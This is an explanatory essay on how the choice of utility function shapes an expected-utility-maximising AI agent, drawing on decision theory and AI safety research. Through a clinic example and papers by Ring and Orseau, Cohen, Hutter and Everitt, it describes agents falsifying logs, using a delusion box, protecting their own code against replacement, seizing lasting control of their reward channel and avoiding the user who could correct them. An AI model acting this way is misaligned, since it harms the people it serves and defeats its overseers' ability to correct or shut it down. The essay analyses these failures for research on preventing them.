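# How the choice of utility function changes what an expected-utility-maximising AI agent does

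## What expected-utility maximisation settles and what it leaves open

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. An agent that maximises expected utility works out this average for every act open to it and takes the act with the highest. Economists and philosophers use this rule as a standard of rational choice for people. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it as a model of a capable machine agent, whose behaviour follows from its utility function and its beliefs about what its acts will lead to. If two such agents share the same beliefs and face the same options, then, ties aside, any difference in what they do comes from their utility functions. Anyone who builds or has to approve such an agent needs to know that the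 theory decides the form of its utility function but almost nothing about the content.

### The rule and its parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the rule with a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The problem has acts (take it or leave it), states of the world that the walker cannot control (rain or no rain), and outcomes, the things the walker cares about for their own sake: dry with free hands, dry but lugging an umbrella, or wet. Write $P_A(o)$ for the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ for the utility of that outcome. Then

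$$EU(A) = \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

and the rule is to choose the act with the highest $EU$.

A walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The utilities are 10 for staying dry without carrying an umbrella, 5 for staying dry while carrying one, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

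The middle outcome's position on the scale from worst to best changed, from halfway up with the first numbers to only a third of the way up with the second. Leaving the umbrella gives a 40% chance of the best outcome, so taking it is right exactly when the middle outcome is more than 40% of the way up. A designer who ranks every outcome correctly can therefore still build an agent that makes the wrong choice if the spacing between the utilities is wrong.

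The formula also contains a probability, and people disagree about which one belongs there. An online essay, *the entangled dimensions of decision theory 5*, separates the question of how to value a prospect from the question of which prospect goes with each act. The agent could use what it would expect after learning that it had chosen the act, or what the act would cause. These agree in most situations but differ in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where a good predictor has already put a million dollars in a closed box, but only if she foresaw that the agent would turn down a visible thousand. An agent that uses the first method turns down the thousand and one that uses the second takes it, even if both value money in the same way. No choice of $U$ resolves this dispute, because it is about $P_A$.

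### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Why take an average at all, and not, say, look only at the worst case? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning options that carry known probabilities of various outcomes, and worked out which patterns of preference an average can represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms:

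1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity. If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence. If B is at least as good as A, that stays true when the agent faces the same added chance of some third thing C on both sides.

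The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Continuity looks wrong to people who think that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, though the same people will accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence is the most contested of the four. Many people violate it in a pair of lottery choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and see nothing irrational in their answers.

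By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof builds this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. For example, if someone ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok below Cardiff, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. By independence, the agent can replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing how good the lottery is. The lottery is then equivalent to a single gamble between the best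 and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the scale had run from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 4, because each new number is four times the old one, plus one. In general, preferences fix the utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each changes no choices. A utility of 1,000 is therefore not high or low in itself. Nor can anyone compare it with another person's 1,000 without further assumptions, which becomes a problem when an agent has to serve more than one person.

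Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both a probability function and a utility function from a richer set of axioms about preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as still the prevailing account of how to choose means to given ends. It also lists four standing challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

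The axioms don't specify what the outcomes are. The preferences need not be selfish; a person who would die to save her child can satisfy all four axioms. The mathematics is also compatible with different meanings of "utility". Bentham and the other classical utilitarians meant pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now mean only a measure of preference, and the philosopher John Broome reads it as a measure of how good an outcome objectively is.

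The theorem starts with preferences and derives a utility function from them, but a designer writes the utility function first, and this determines the agent's preferences. Any agent that maximises the expectation of a (bounded, say) utility function automatically satisfies the four axioms, so checking the axioms cannot reveal a bad specification. An agent whose utility depends only on the figure in a log file satisfies them just as well as one whose utility depends on whether patients recover.

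### Utility, reward, return and welfare

In most formal models of AI agents, the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation from the environment. In reinforcement learning it also receives a reward, a number that the training process or environment computes. The history is the record of everything so far, and a policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. For example, three rewards of 1 in a row, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

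Reward is a signal that designers choose in the hope that it tracks something good, but an agent can receive it when nothing good has happened. Welfare is how well the lives of the people affected go, whether or not any signal reaches the agent. Utility is whatever the utility function measures, so a designer can set it equal to return (cumulative reward), to some account of welfare, or to something else. The everyday sense of "utility" causes much confusion because it makes an agent that "maximises utility" sound like one that benefits people.

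Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows how the loop and the rule fit together. Hibbard specifies an agent by three things: a utility function $u$ on histories, a model $\rho$ that gives the probability of each next observation, and a discount $\gamma$. The value of a history $h$ is its own utility plus the discounted value of the best continuation, and the value of an action $a$ is an average over the observations $o$ that might follow:

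$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

The policy is to pick the action with the highest $v(ha)$. The second equation is the expected-utility formula with histories as the outcomes. An agent that maximises return is the special case in which $u(h)$ is the latest reward in $h$.

If utility can be any function of the history, a best policy may not exist. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that keeps waiting for that reason never presses the button and gets 0. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies general utility functions in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent that maximises expected return over all computable environments. To rule out cases like the button, the paper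 requires that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. This is a kind of continuity, but a different condition from the axiom of the same name. Return meets it when rewards are bounded and discounted in the ordinary way, which is one reason return is convenient to maximise.

### A clinic with four options

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to schedule appointments for two groups of patients. Software reads the clinic's log, computes a performance score and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent has four options, and it knows how each would affect the health of both groups. Assume that one unit of health gain means the same in either group.

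| Option | Gains to the two groups | Recorded score (expected) | Expected total gain | Expected square root of total gain | Expected square root of smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify the log | 0 and 0 | **10** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat easy cases first | 9 and 1 | 8 | 10 | **3.16** | 1.00 |
| Treat the sickest first | 4 and 4 | 6 | 8 | 2.83 | **2.00** |
| Try an untested scheme | even chance of 12 and 12, or 0 and 0 | 7 | **12** | 2.45 | 1.73 |

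Each of the last four columns shows a quantity the agent might maximise. The agent chooses a different option under each, even though the options and its beliefs stay the same.

If utility is the recorded score, the agent falsifies the log. This is reward tampering, which means raising reward by interfering with how the system produces or reports it. The agent correctly predicts that this will not help the patients, and a better model of medicine would not change its choice, because their health is not part of its utility function.

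If utility is the total gain in health, the agent chooses the untested scheme, because a 50% chance of 24 has an expected utility of 12 and the best certain option has a utility of 10. If utility is the square root of the total, the agent is more cautious and chooses the certain 10. The four possible totals of 24, 10, 8 and 0 keep their order, but the square root of 24 is only 4.90, so a 50% chance of it has an expected utility of 2.45, while the certain 10 has a utility of 3.16. As in the umbrella problem, changing the spacing between utilities changes the choice even though the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Multiplying all the totals by a hundred or adding seven to each would not change the agent's choice.

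The last column counts only the gain of whichever group gains less. It uses a simple social welfare function (a rule that combines many people's welfare into one number), with a square root that adds the same caution about risk. The agent chooses the sickest-first schedule, which scores 2.00, against 1.73 for the untested scheme. That result depends on both the social welfare function and the square root. Without the square root, the expected smaller gain is 6 for the untested scheme and 4 for sickest first, so the agent chooses the untested scheme. A designer who wanted to protect the worse-off group but ignored risk would therefore get an agent that takes an even chance of leaving both groups with nothing.

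### The objection that every behaviour maximises something

If the axioms allow a utility function to have any content, "this agent maximises expected utility" may tell us nothing about the agent. Rohin Shah has pressed this point, and Grace (2021) restates it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before disputing it. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground perfectly maximises a utility function that returns 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. A rock, or a random number generator wired to a motor, also maximises a function defined the same way.

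Money pumps do not settle whether an agent is irrational, because anyone caught trading in circles can say they wanted the trades themselves. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she began, with less money, but as Grace notes, nobody thinks the airline has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. In Hibbard's framework, if outcomes are whole histories, two different actions never lead to the same outcome, since the histories already differ in the action. The independence axiom concerns lotteries that share a component, and the actions such an agent actually chooses between never share one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same worry about human choice, that a critic can redescribe any apparently irrational preference until it fits the theory, which makes the theory "effectively vacuous" as a standard.

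The objection is logically correct. The fact that some utility function fits an agent implies nothing about how the agent will behave, including whether it will be dangerous or safe. But the function in the construction only records the agent's policy, assigning 1 to what the agent does and 0 to everything else. Writing it down requires already knowing what the agent does in every situation, so it can't be used to predict anything.

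Grace has two replies. First, a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Second, coherence depends on how behaviour fits with what is going on inside the agent, so an agent is not coherent just because an outsider can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is more plausible that the program has ordinary preferences about money and gyms and weighs them inconsistently than that it wanted exactly that sequence. If it is inconsistent, the program or its makers have a reason to fix it, and the fix will change what it does. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and she points out that humans still make Allais choices.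 Her argument also requires the agent to contain something like preferences, and whether a given trained model does has to be tested by experiment.

The more useful reply for a designer is to restrict what utility may depend on. Suppose observers see the clinic's agent falsify the log. That behaviour fits both the whole-history function and "utility is the recorded score", but not "utility is total health gain". Now the clinic moves the log to a system the agent cannot edit, so trying to falsify it scores 0. If utility is the recorded score, the agent will switch to easy cases, which score 8. The whole-history function gives no prediction here, because someone has to watch the agent before filling in the next entry.

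Restricting what utility can depend on can also support general results. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with rewards that depend on the state. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown where shutdown would remove options. The theorem doesn't establish which reward functions a real training process would produce. The tendency also disappears if utility can be any function of the full record of actions and observations.

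However, a utility function restricted to the clinic's final state cannot distinguish between a patient who agreed to wait and one whom the agent misled into waiting, if both end up equally healthy and that state contains no record of the difference.

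## Choosing what utility measures: the reward signal, observations or the state of the world

The clinic's designers could base utility on the reward signal, which is the score the software sends to the agent; on the agent's observations more broadly, such as whether the log on its screen lists every patient as recovered; or on the state of the world, which here is the patients' health. The choice hardly matters while the log is accurate and the agent cannot alter it, because healthier patients produce a better log and a better log produces a higher score. The choice matters when the agent can alter the log or the scoring software, and a more capable agent will find more ways to do so.

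### AIXI and the delusion box

Much of the theory here concerns AIXI, an agent defined to predict and plan about as well as possible. If it does something its designers would hate, the cause is therefore what it maximises rather than a lack of skill. AIXI treats every computer program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis about its environment. It gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and it drops every program whose output contradicts what it has seen. For each action, it then takes the weighted average of future reward over the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing well, and it chooses the action with the highest average.

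In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents of this type a delusion box, a device that rewrites the agent's observations before they reach it. Each action then consists of an ordinary action on the world and a short program that the box applies to the incoming observations. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The box stands for anything that lets an agent control its own inputs, from a bug in a sensor to write access to a log file.

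Take the agent that maximises reward, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it uses the box, it can set its reward to 1 wherever the box exists, so using it is worth at least $P$. If it doesn't, it gets $r$ where the box exists and at most 1 where there is none, so abstaining is worth at most $Pr + (1 - P)$. Using the box is therefore better once

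$$P > Pr + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

For $r$ = 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the thresholds are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.91. An agent that already earns a high reward has less to gain, so it needs to be surer, but the threshold stays below 1 for any $r$ below 1. If the box is real, the agent can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. In the clinic, the best honest schedule scores 8 out of 10, so $r$ is 0.8 and the agent falsifies the log once it is more than 83% sure that it can.

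The inequality favours honest behaviour because it assumes that the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. If the agent would earn only $r$ there too, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, it switches as soon as $P$ exceeds $r$. This threshold is never higher than $1/(2-r)$, and it is much lower for a mediocre agent.

### Goals and predictions that depend on observations

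Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not stop it from using the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations pass some test, and each step of delay halves the value. The agent programs the box to output the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test. Suppose that sequence takes three steps, while passing the test without the box takes eight. Using the box is then worth at least $P/8$ and passing the test without it is worth 1/256, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/32. The longer the test takes to pass without the box, the lower this threshold, so a weaker belief is enough for the agent to use the box.

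The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. The real world is too complicated to predict without errors, so the agent sets the box to output something monotonous and predicts that.

A knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility from a history that was less probable at the start, because an improbable history rules out more hypotheses. A box that runs a program the agent wrote can only return what the agent put there, which teaches it nothing about the world. The agent may try the box to learn how it works, but it won't keep using it. Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That conclusion is hard to accept if the agent is to run a clinic, because its utility takes no account of patients and it might learn a great deal from a treatment with bizarre, unforeseen effects.

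Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their inequality for the reward agent is easy to check by hand. Their argument for the knowledge-seeking agent is looser because it concerns a version that already knows the true environment. They expect a version that has to learn the environment to behave in much the same way.

### Why the reward agent protects its own code

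So far nothing could happen to the agent while it used the box. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the environment, where something might overwrite it. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step until its code is replaced, after which the reward is always 0. Its reward is thus 1 exactly when its code has survived, which is also the utility function of an agent built only to preserve its code. Since the two agents look equally far ahead, they behave the same way.

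The case is artificial, and the argument assumes that the agent already knows its environment, but it shows a practical difference between reward and other observations. The reward agent has to overwrite only one number and can keep its other observations accurate, so it can still see threats coming, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves and can no longer see what is happening around them. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then switch on the box.

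### How an agent might discover where its reward comes from

An agent needs some reason to believe in the box before it will use it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show how an advanced agent would find one in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), and Cohen goes through their argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. They grant the designers a magic box (no relation to the delusion box) that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. On the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, reward equals the number that the camera sees. The argument then needs these premises:

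1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. It could not do well in unfamiliar settings otherwise.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it looks for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out thinking the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. It can test the two cheaply.
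5. It can gain lasting control over the camera, even if people resist.

The first and third premises imply that the agent takes both hypotheses seriously, and the second and fourth imply that it tests them. It might hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the distal hypothesis is false, and from then on the agent maximises the number in front of the camera. Its best plan is to make sure that nothing can ever interfere, because people would switch it off if it only covered the camera for an afternoon. The agent also never reaches a point where it has done enough. If more resources would cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it goes after them. In an article for The Decoder, the authors concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely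 be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already reviewed the case that AIXI itself would seek arbitrary power to intervene in its reward.

Cohen accepts that the third premise fails for a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one involving planet Earth, a computer on it and a simulated game, so a rational planner would spend no effort on the second. The premise becomes more plausible as the agent's job gets broader. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work needs very little extra to represent the idea that its reward passes through a camera or computer.

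One interviewer suggested training the agent out of the mistake by deliberately putting the paper in front of the camera a few times. Cohen replied that the designers would also need a way to tell the agent that those rewards don't count, such as a button. A slightly amended proximal hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button, would still fit what the agent has observed. Enough such amendments might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like someone to investigate that.

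The other interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just alter its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that an agent that did only this would expect to be shut down the next day. That answer holds for an agent that looks far ahead. One that counts only its next few rewards could alter its code and ignore the consequences, and it would also have little reason to run the experiment in the first place. Cohen says designers can deliberately break the second premise, and has designed an agent for which it fails.

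If the first four premises hold, they establish only that the agent would prefer to control its reward. The conclusion that this endangers everyone else depends on the fifth. The argument applies only to agents that choose actions to maximise reward, and whether training produces such agents has to be tested by experiment.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give anyone who entered it whatever experiences they liked, and asked whether people would want to enter. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the machine to distinguish an agent that maximises reward from one whose utility depends on the state of the world. The first agent enters because the machine offers the most pleasant delusions, while the second stays out because entering would make it useless to the real world.

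Suppose the clinic's agent could enter a machine that displays a perfect log forever, while the real clinic goes without a scheduler. If its utility is the score or the contents of the log, it enters. If its utility is the patients' health, it stays out, because it predicts that they will get worse without it. Inside the machine it would believe that they were all well, but this does not affect its decision, because it compares its options using the beliefs it has before entering.

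A utility function defined over states of the world can still lead an agent to delude itself, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. If utility depends on a sensor reading 10, the agent will manipulate the sensor to get that reading. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function of this kind, and their proof that an agent has no incentive to delude itself applies only when utility ignores the condition of the sensors. The specification therefore has to pick out the right part of the world and leave out the instruments that measure it.

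### Utility computed from a learned model

No agent has direct access to the state of the world, so it has to compute its utility from something it does have. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes two steps. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the variables inside the model. It can't be certain of their values, so it averages over the possible sequences $z$ of internal states:

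$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Suppose utility is 1 if a patient is healthy and 0 if not, and the agent thinks the probability that the patient is healthy is 0.6. A genuine log entry reporting a recovery might raise this to 0.95. If the agent writes the entry itself, its history includes that action, so the entry is no evidence of recovery and the probability stays at 0.6. This is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

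Hibbard tests the idea on two small environments, and in both the agent leaves its observations alone. In the simpler one, the agent can see a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and it scores a point whenever its guess on the previous step matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observation, it can only guess at random, and averages 0.5. In the other environment, three variables run through a seven-step cycle with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of them and has to match the third. Overwriting its observations would hide the slips and make its guesses less accurate.

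These are worked examples, and Hibbard does not claim a proof for any broad class of agents. Both examples depend on the environment being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, though it would still have no reason to prefer the delusion box.

Hibbard also proves that an agent that rewrites its own program only when doing so strictly increases its expected utility will never change its utility function, provided that the environment can neither read nor alter the program. The agent judges every possible change by its current utility function, and by that standard a replacement can't do better. So it won't adopt a function that makes delusion attractive, but it also won't fix errors its designers made in the current one.

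### Attaching utility to the right concept

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the designer must describe what matters and rely on the agent to find it. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can refer to its variables directly. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a model-based utility function. The physical world falls between these cases. A designer who wants "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" can supply a name, photographs and a description of health, and the agent must match them to structures in its model. It may find no match, or several. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and expects human designers to know enough about the world to write workable descriptions.

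A more likely problem is a match that is only nearly right. Suppose the designers show the clinic's agent many recovered patients, and it picks out the structure "patients who have stopped booking appointments". That fits every example, but it also covers patients who gave up or died. The agent can then raise its utility by making appointments hard to book, without altering the log or deceiving itself.

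Further observation doesn't correct the wrong concept, because everything happens as the agent predicted, including patients no longer booking. An agent that instead has a false belief about medicine, and so overrates the untested scheme, will try it, see the patients get worse and revise its estimate, as long as its observations reveal the result.

A utility function that takes its input from a learned model can also fail when the model changes how it represents the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor might store it as (0.1, 0.9). If the utility function still treats the first number as the probability of state 1, the agent reverses its behaviour although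 nothing outside it has changed.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter published in December 2025, generalises AIXI itself. It proves that an optimal policy exists for every utility function that meets the continuity condition described earlier, so AIXI can be defined without rewards. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop producing output, so the designer must also decide whether to treat this as the agent's death and assign a utility to the history that breaks off, or to treat the rest of the history as unknown. The paper explores a cautious version of the second option, in which the agent assumes the worst continuation.

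The utility in this result still depends on the history of actions and observations, not on the state of the world. The permitted functions include some that lead the agent to respect the patients and others that lead it to the delusion box. The theorem doesn't help a designer choose between them.

### Learning the utility function from reward

Giving an agent rewards is easier than describing health in terms of a model that doesn't exist yet. Everitt and Hutter try to keep the convenience of rewards in value reinforcement learning, where the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function.

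Without further precautions, an agent that treats reward as evidence about its true utility function has an incentive to manipulate that evidence. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent is unsure which of two utility functions is the true one. A loss is worth −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and +1 under the second, which has probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can also set its sensor to always report a reward of 1. Its best plan is to do this and lose on purpose. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under the first function, so the agent becomes certain that the second, which is easier to satisfy, is the true one. Everitt and Hutter prove that this problem is general. After a reward of $r$ in some state, only the utility functions that give that state a utility of $r$ remain possible, so expected utility always equals expected reward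 and the agent acts like a plain reward maximiser.

Their remedy compares the probability the agent gives to the sensor reporting a certain reward in a state with the probability it gives to the true utility function assigning that reward. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities match in every state that might result. After a loss with a fixed sensor, the sensor is certain to report 1, but the chance that a loss is really worth 1 is only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. With an accurate sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

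Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule scores each action $a$ by

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_u w(u)\, u(s)$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $w(u)$ is the agent's present confidence in the utility function $u$. The reward has disappeared from the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by influencing it. It can still learn. Looking in the fridge may tell me whether there is milk, but my decision to look should not. In a toy model with five situations and four sensor settings, the plain reward agent always picked the setting that reported the maximum. Under most parameter settings, the rule left the other agent with only honest sensors to choose from.

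The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also needs a starting distribution over utility functions that agrees with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensor is accurate, and how to build one is an open question. A deeper problem is that the candidate utility functions might include "whatever the sensor reads". This function fits every reward the agent will ever receive, accurate or not, so no evidence can count against it. It is another form of Cohen's proximal hypothesis. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may start with too little weight to matter, but that depends on which candidates the designer supplies.

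### Removing the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering that the delusion box combines. The clinic's agent could rewrite the scoring program, or it could leave the program alone and feed it a false log. They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes represent the agent's decisions, the rewards and other variables, and arrows represent causal influence. An agent, however capable, can have an incentive to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

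The main remedy for tampering with the scoring program is to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. Let $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ be the reward for state $S_t$, where $\Theta_t$ specifies the reward function in force at step $t$. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future steps, and can raise it by changing $\Theta_t$. The modified agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead. It can't change $\Theta_k$, which is already in place, and if it later installs a function that gives every state the maximum reward, those rewards don't count towards the sum.

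The agent's future self may still act on a different function, so designers must decide how the agent plans for this. Everitt and colleagues compare the options in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles flips the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

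| Design | Behaviour in the grid | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward arrives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds | – |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about the world and scores only states |
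| Uses its current function and plans as if it would never change | Does not avoid the user or use the tiles, and gathers diamonds | As above, except that the function may carry information |
| Tries to learn the function the user intends | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds | A correct account of how the user's input relates to the user's wishes |
| Uses the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | An accurate model of how the user makes updates |

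The agent that plans for changes protects its mistaken utility function from the one person who could correct it. That is useful only if accidental damage to the function is a bigger worry than an error in it. The agent that ignores changes accepts corrections but doesn't anticipate them. The two learning designs do anticipate them, but each has weaknesses. An agent eager to learn what the user wants might force the user to answer its questions. An agent with a wrong model of how users express themselves might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

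The conditions in the last column can fail in ordinary situations. If other parties can read the agent's reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function also has a reason to make one if the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

None of this stops the agent from feeding false inputs to an intact reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and the function counts them as real. One answer is to base reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If any fixed policy does the job reliably, some function of that history rewards exactly that policy, but anyone who could write the function down could install the policy directly. Everitt and colleagues therefore return to Hibbard's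 idea and compute reward from the agent's beliefs, using the agent's current model. An agent that added the fake diamonds itself need not believe they are real, and if it doesn't, they earn it no reward.

For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult if they are stored in a neural network that nobody can read. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, since beliefs can't contain information that the history lacks. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is still more promising than protecting the reward process with isolation or encryption, because a capable enough agent may get round most defences. They also say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. An agent that doesn't want to tamper will still pursue the function it has, so if the clinic's function counts only the patients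 who answer the follow-up survey, the agent has no reason to help the rest.

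## Choosing whose interests count: the agent's own payoff or the welfare of all

Every designer of a utility function chooses whose interests count, deliberately or not, for example by counting only the patients who answer a survey. Utility can depend on the agent's own reward, the welfare of the person it works for, or the welfare of everyone its actions affect. Agents built in these three ways will treat strangers very differently.

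### Is a reward maximiser a utilitarian?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning builds hedonistic act utilitarianism into the agent. On this moral theory, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. On Roff's account, a utilitarian judges acts by their consequences and needs a non-moral measure of good consequences, because defining them as "the good ones" would be circular. Pleasure serves as that measure, so the utilitarian picks the act expected to produce the most pleasure. A reinforcement learner chooses in the same way, with reward in place of pleasure.

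Roff thinks old objections to utilitarianism reappear as problems in AI safety, as they should if the logic is the same. An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its surroundings will damage the others, much as a utilitarian may override one person's rights to increase total welfare. Reward hacking resembles Jeremy Bentham's view that pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. A consistent hedonist would also enter Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a pleasurable life.

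Reinforcement learners resemble utilitarians in maximising and in relying on a signal, but the comparison fails over whose pleasure counts. Roff concedes that utilitarianism "is not a doctrine of egoism", and that a reinforcement learner isn't inherently social, since all it has is its reward signal and the instruction to maximise it. This weakens the argument more than Roff allows, because a utilitarian adds up everyone's pleasure, counting her own as one entry in the sum, while a reward maximiser adds up only the rewards it receives. If a patient's pain doesn't affect those rewards, it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

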